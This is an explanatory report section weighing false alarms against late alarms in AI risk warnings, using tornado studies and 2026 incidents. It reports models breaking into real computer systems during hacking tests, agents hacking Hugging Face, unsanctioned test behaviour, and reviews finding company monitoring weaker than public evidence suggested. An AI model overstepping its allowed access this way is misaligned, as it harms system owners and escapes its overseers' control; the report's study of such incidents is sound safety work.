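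The evidence from tornado warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, other things being equal. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives just by warning more or less readily. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were also unrelated to the true figure. The first result deserves somewhat more weight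 because it is based on casualties in real storms rather than on what people report. If false alarms about AI have a similar effect on governments, each one does harm beyond the engineering work and refused requests, and the best time to warn is somewhat later. However, officials hear far fewer warnings about AI than Americans hear about tornadoes, and they can ask to see the evidence.

### Measuring the cost of late alarms

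Companies can count blocked requests every day, but they may learn that an alarm was late only after someone finds the damage. The clearest measurements so far cover how long problems went unnoticed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. They were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR.

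The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. Evidence that the model had broken into a real system existed before the release, but Anthropic did not find it until about six months after the release. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found no further cases of similar severity, but it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise them.

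The incidents revealed little about the models' technical skill, since the tests existed to measure hacking and Anthropic already knew its models were good at it. It learned late that its test environments did not contain the models. AISI reported a separate incident of unsanctioned behaviour during its own hacking tests of Mythos 5. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cites a more serious case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe partly through luck.

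An early warning also does no good if the safeguards are not switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology classifiers did not cover 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and raised its past assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had spent at least seven months building these filters before Opus 4 needed them, but the gap in coverage for these users lasted longer than that head start.

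Some people have tried to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that unnamed people had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was about making a virus more harmful. Amodei said in his reply to Calvin that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts of this kind.

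With one exception, the misuse in the threat report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos. Restricting the strongest models may have worked, but those models were also available for much less of the period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected. Attempts like these make it more plausible that a late alarm in biology would lead to harm, because some people are already looking for this help. But they provide no estimate of how many attempts would succeed without filters, which a developer would need to calculate the harm from a month's delay.

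### How confident evaluators were in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It kept the estimate of risk from automated research at low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the ceiling on the company's best tests of research tasks. METR (2026) had reviewed the previous report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

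Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August assessment of misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models still had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

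The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments did not change any of their conclusions. If they are right about why the risk was low, the reassurance will weaken as models improve. A developer that relies on its models' limitations needs tests that would reveal when those limitations disappear, and METR doubted these methods.

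In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which required AI to have doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company wrote for different readers. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2.

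METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which is 1.5% below the threshold of 2. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. Readers of the public report could conclude that the models had not reached the threshold, although the private report showed that nobody could tell. An early warning threshold is supposed to prompt action when it is unclear whether a model has reached it. A developer that waits until the best estimate is clearly above the threshold loses much of the lead time.

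Anthropic was more confident about biology. Its higher threshold concerns models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons. The company reworded this threshold on 26 May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5, to match the threat more closely. It judged that no model, including Mythos 5, had crossed the threshold, but it still gave Mythos 5 safeguards against this threat.

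The conclusion was the same for the next two versions. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that Anthropic's assessment depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. A company cannot repeat these tests as often as automated ones. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in a post on the model but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's August report, in its discussion of misalignment, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

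*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers should define warning levels between the lower and higher thresholds, since Anthropic already adds safeguards before a model crosses the higher one. The levels would be based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model removes. Outsiders could then see what had prompted a new safeguard. The extra levels share a weakness with Apollo Research's zones, because a single new model might remove several obstacles at once.
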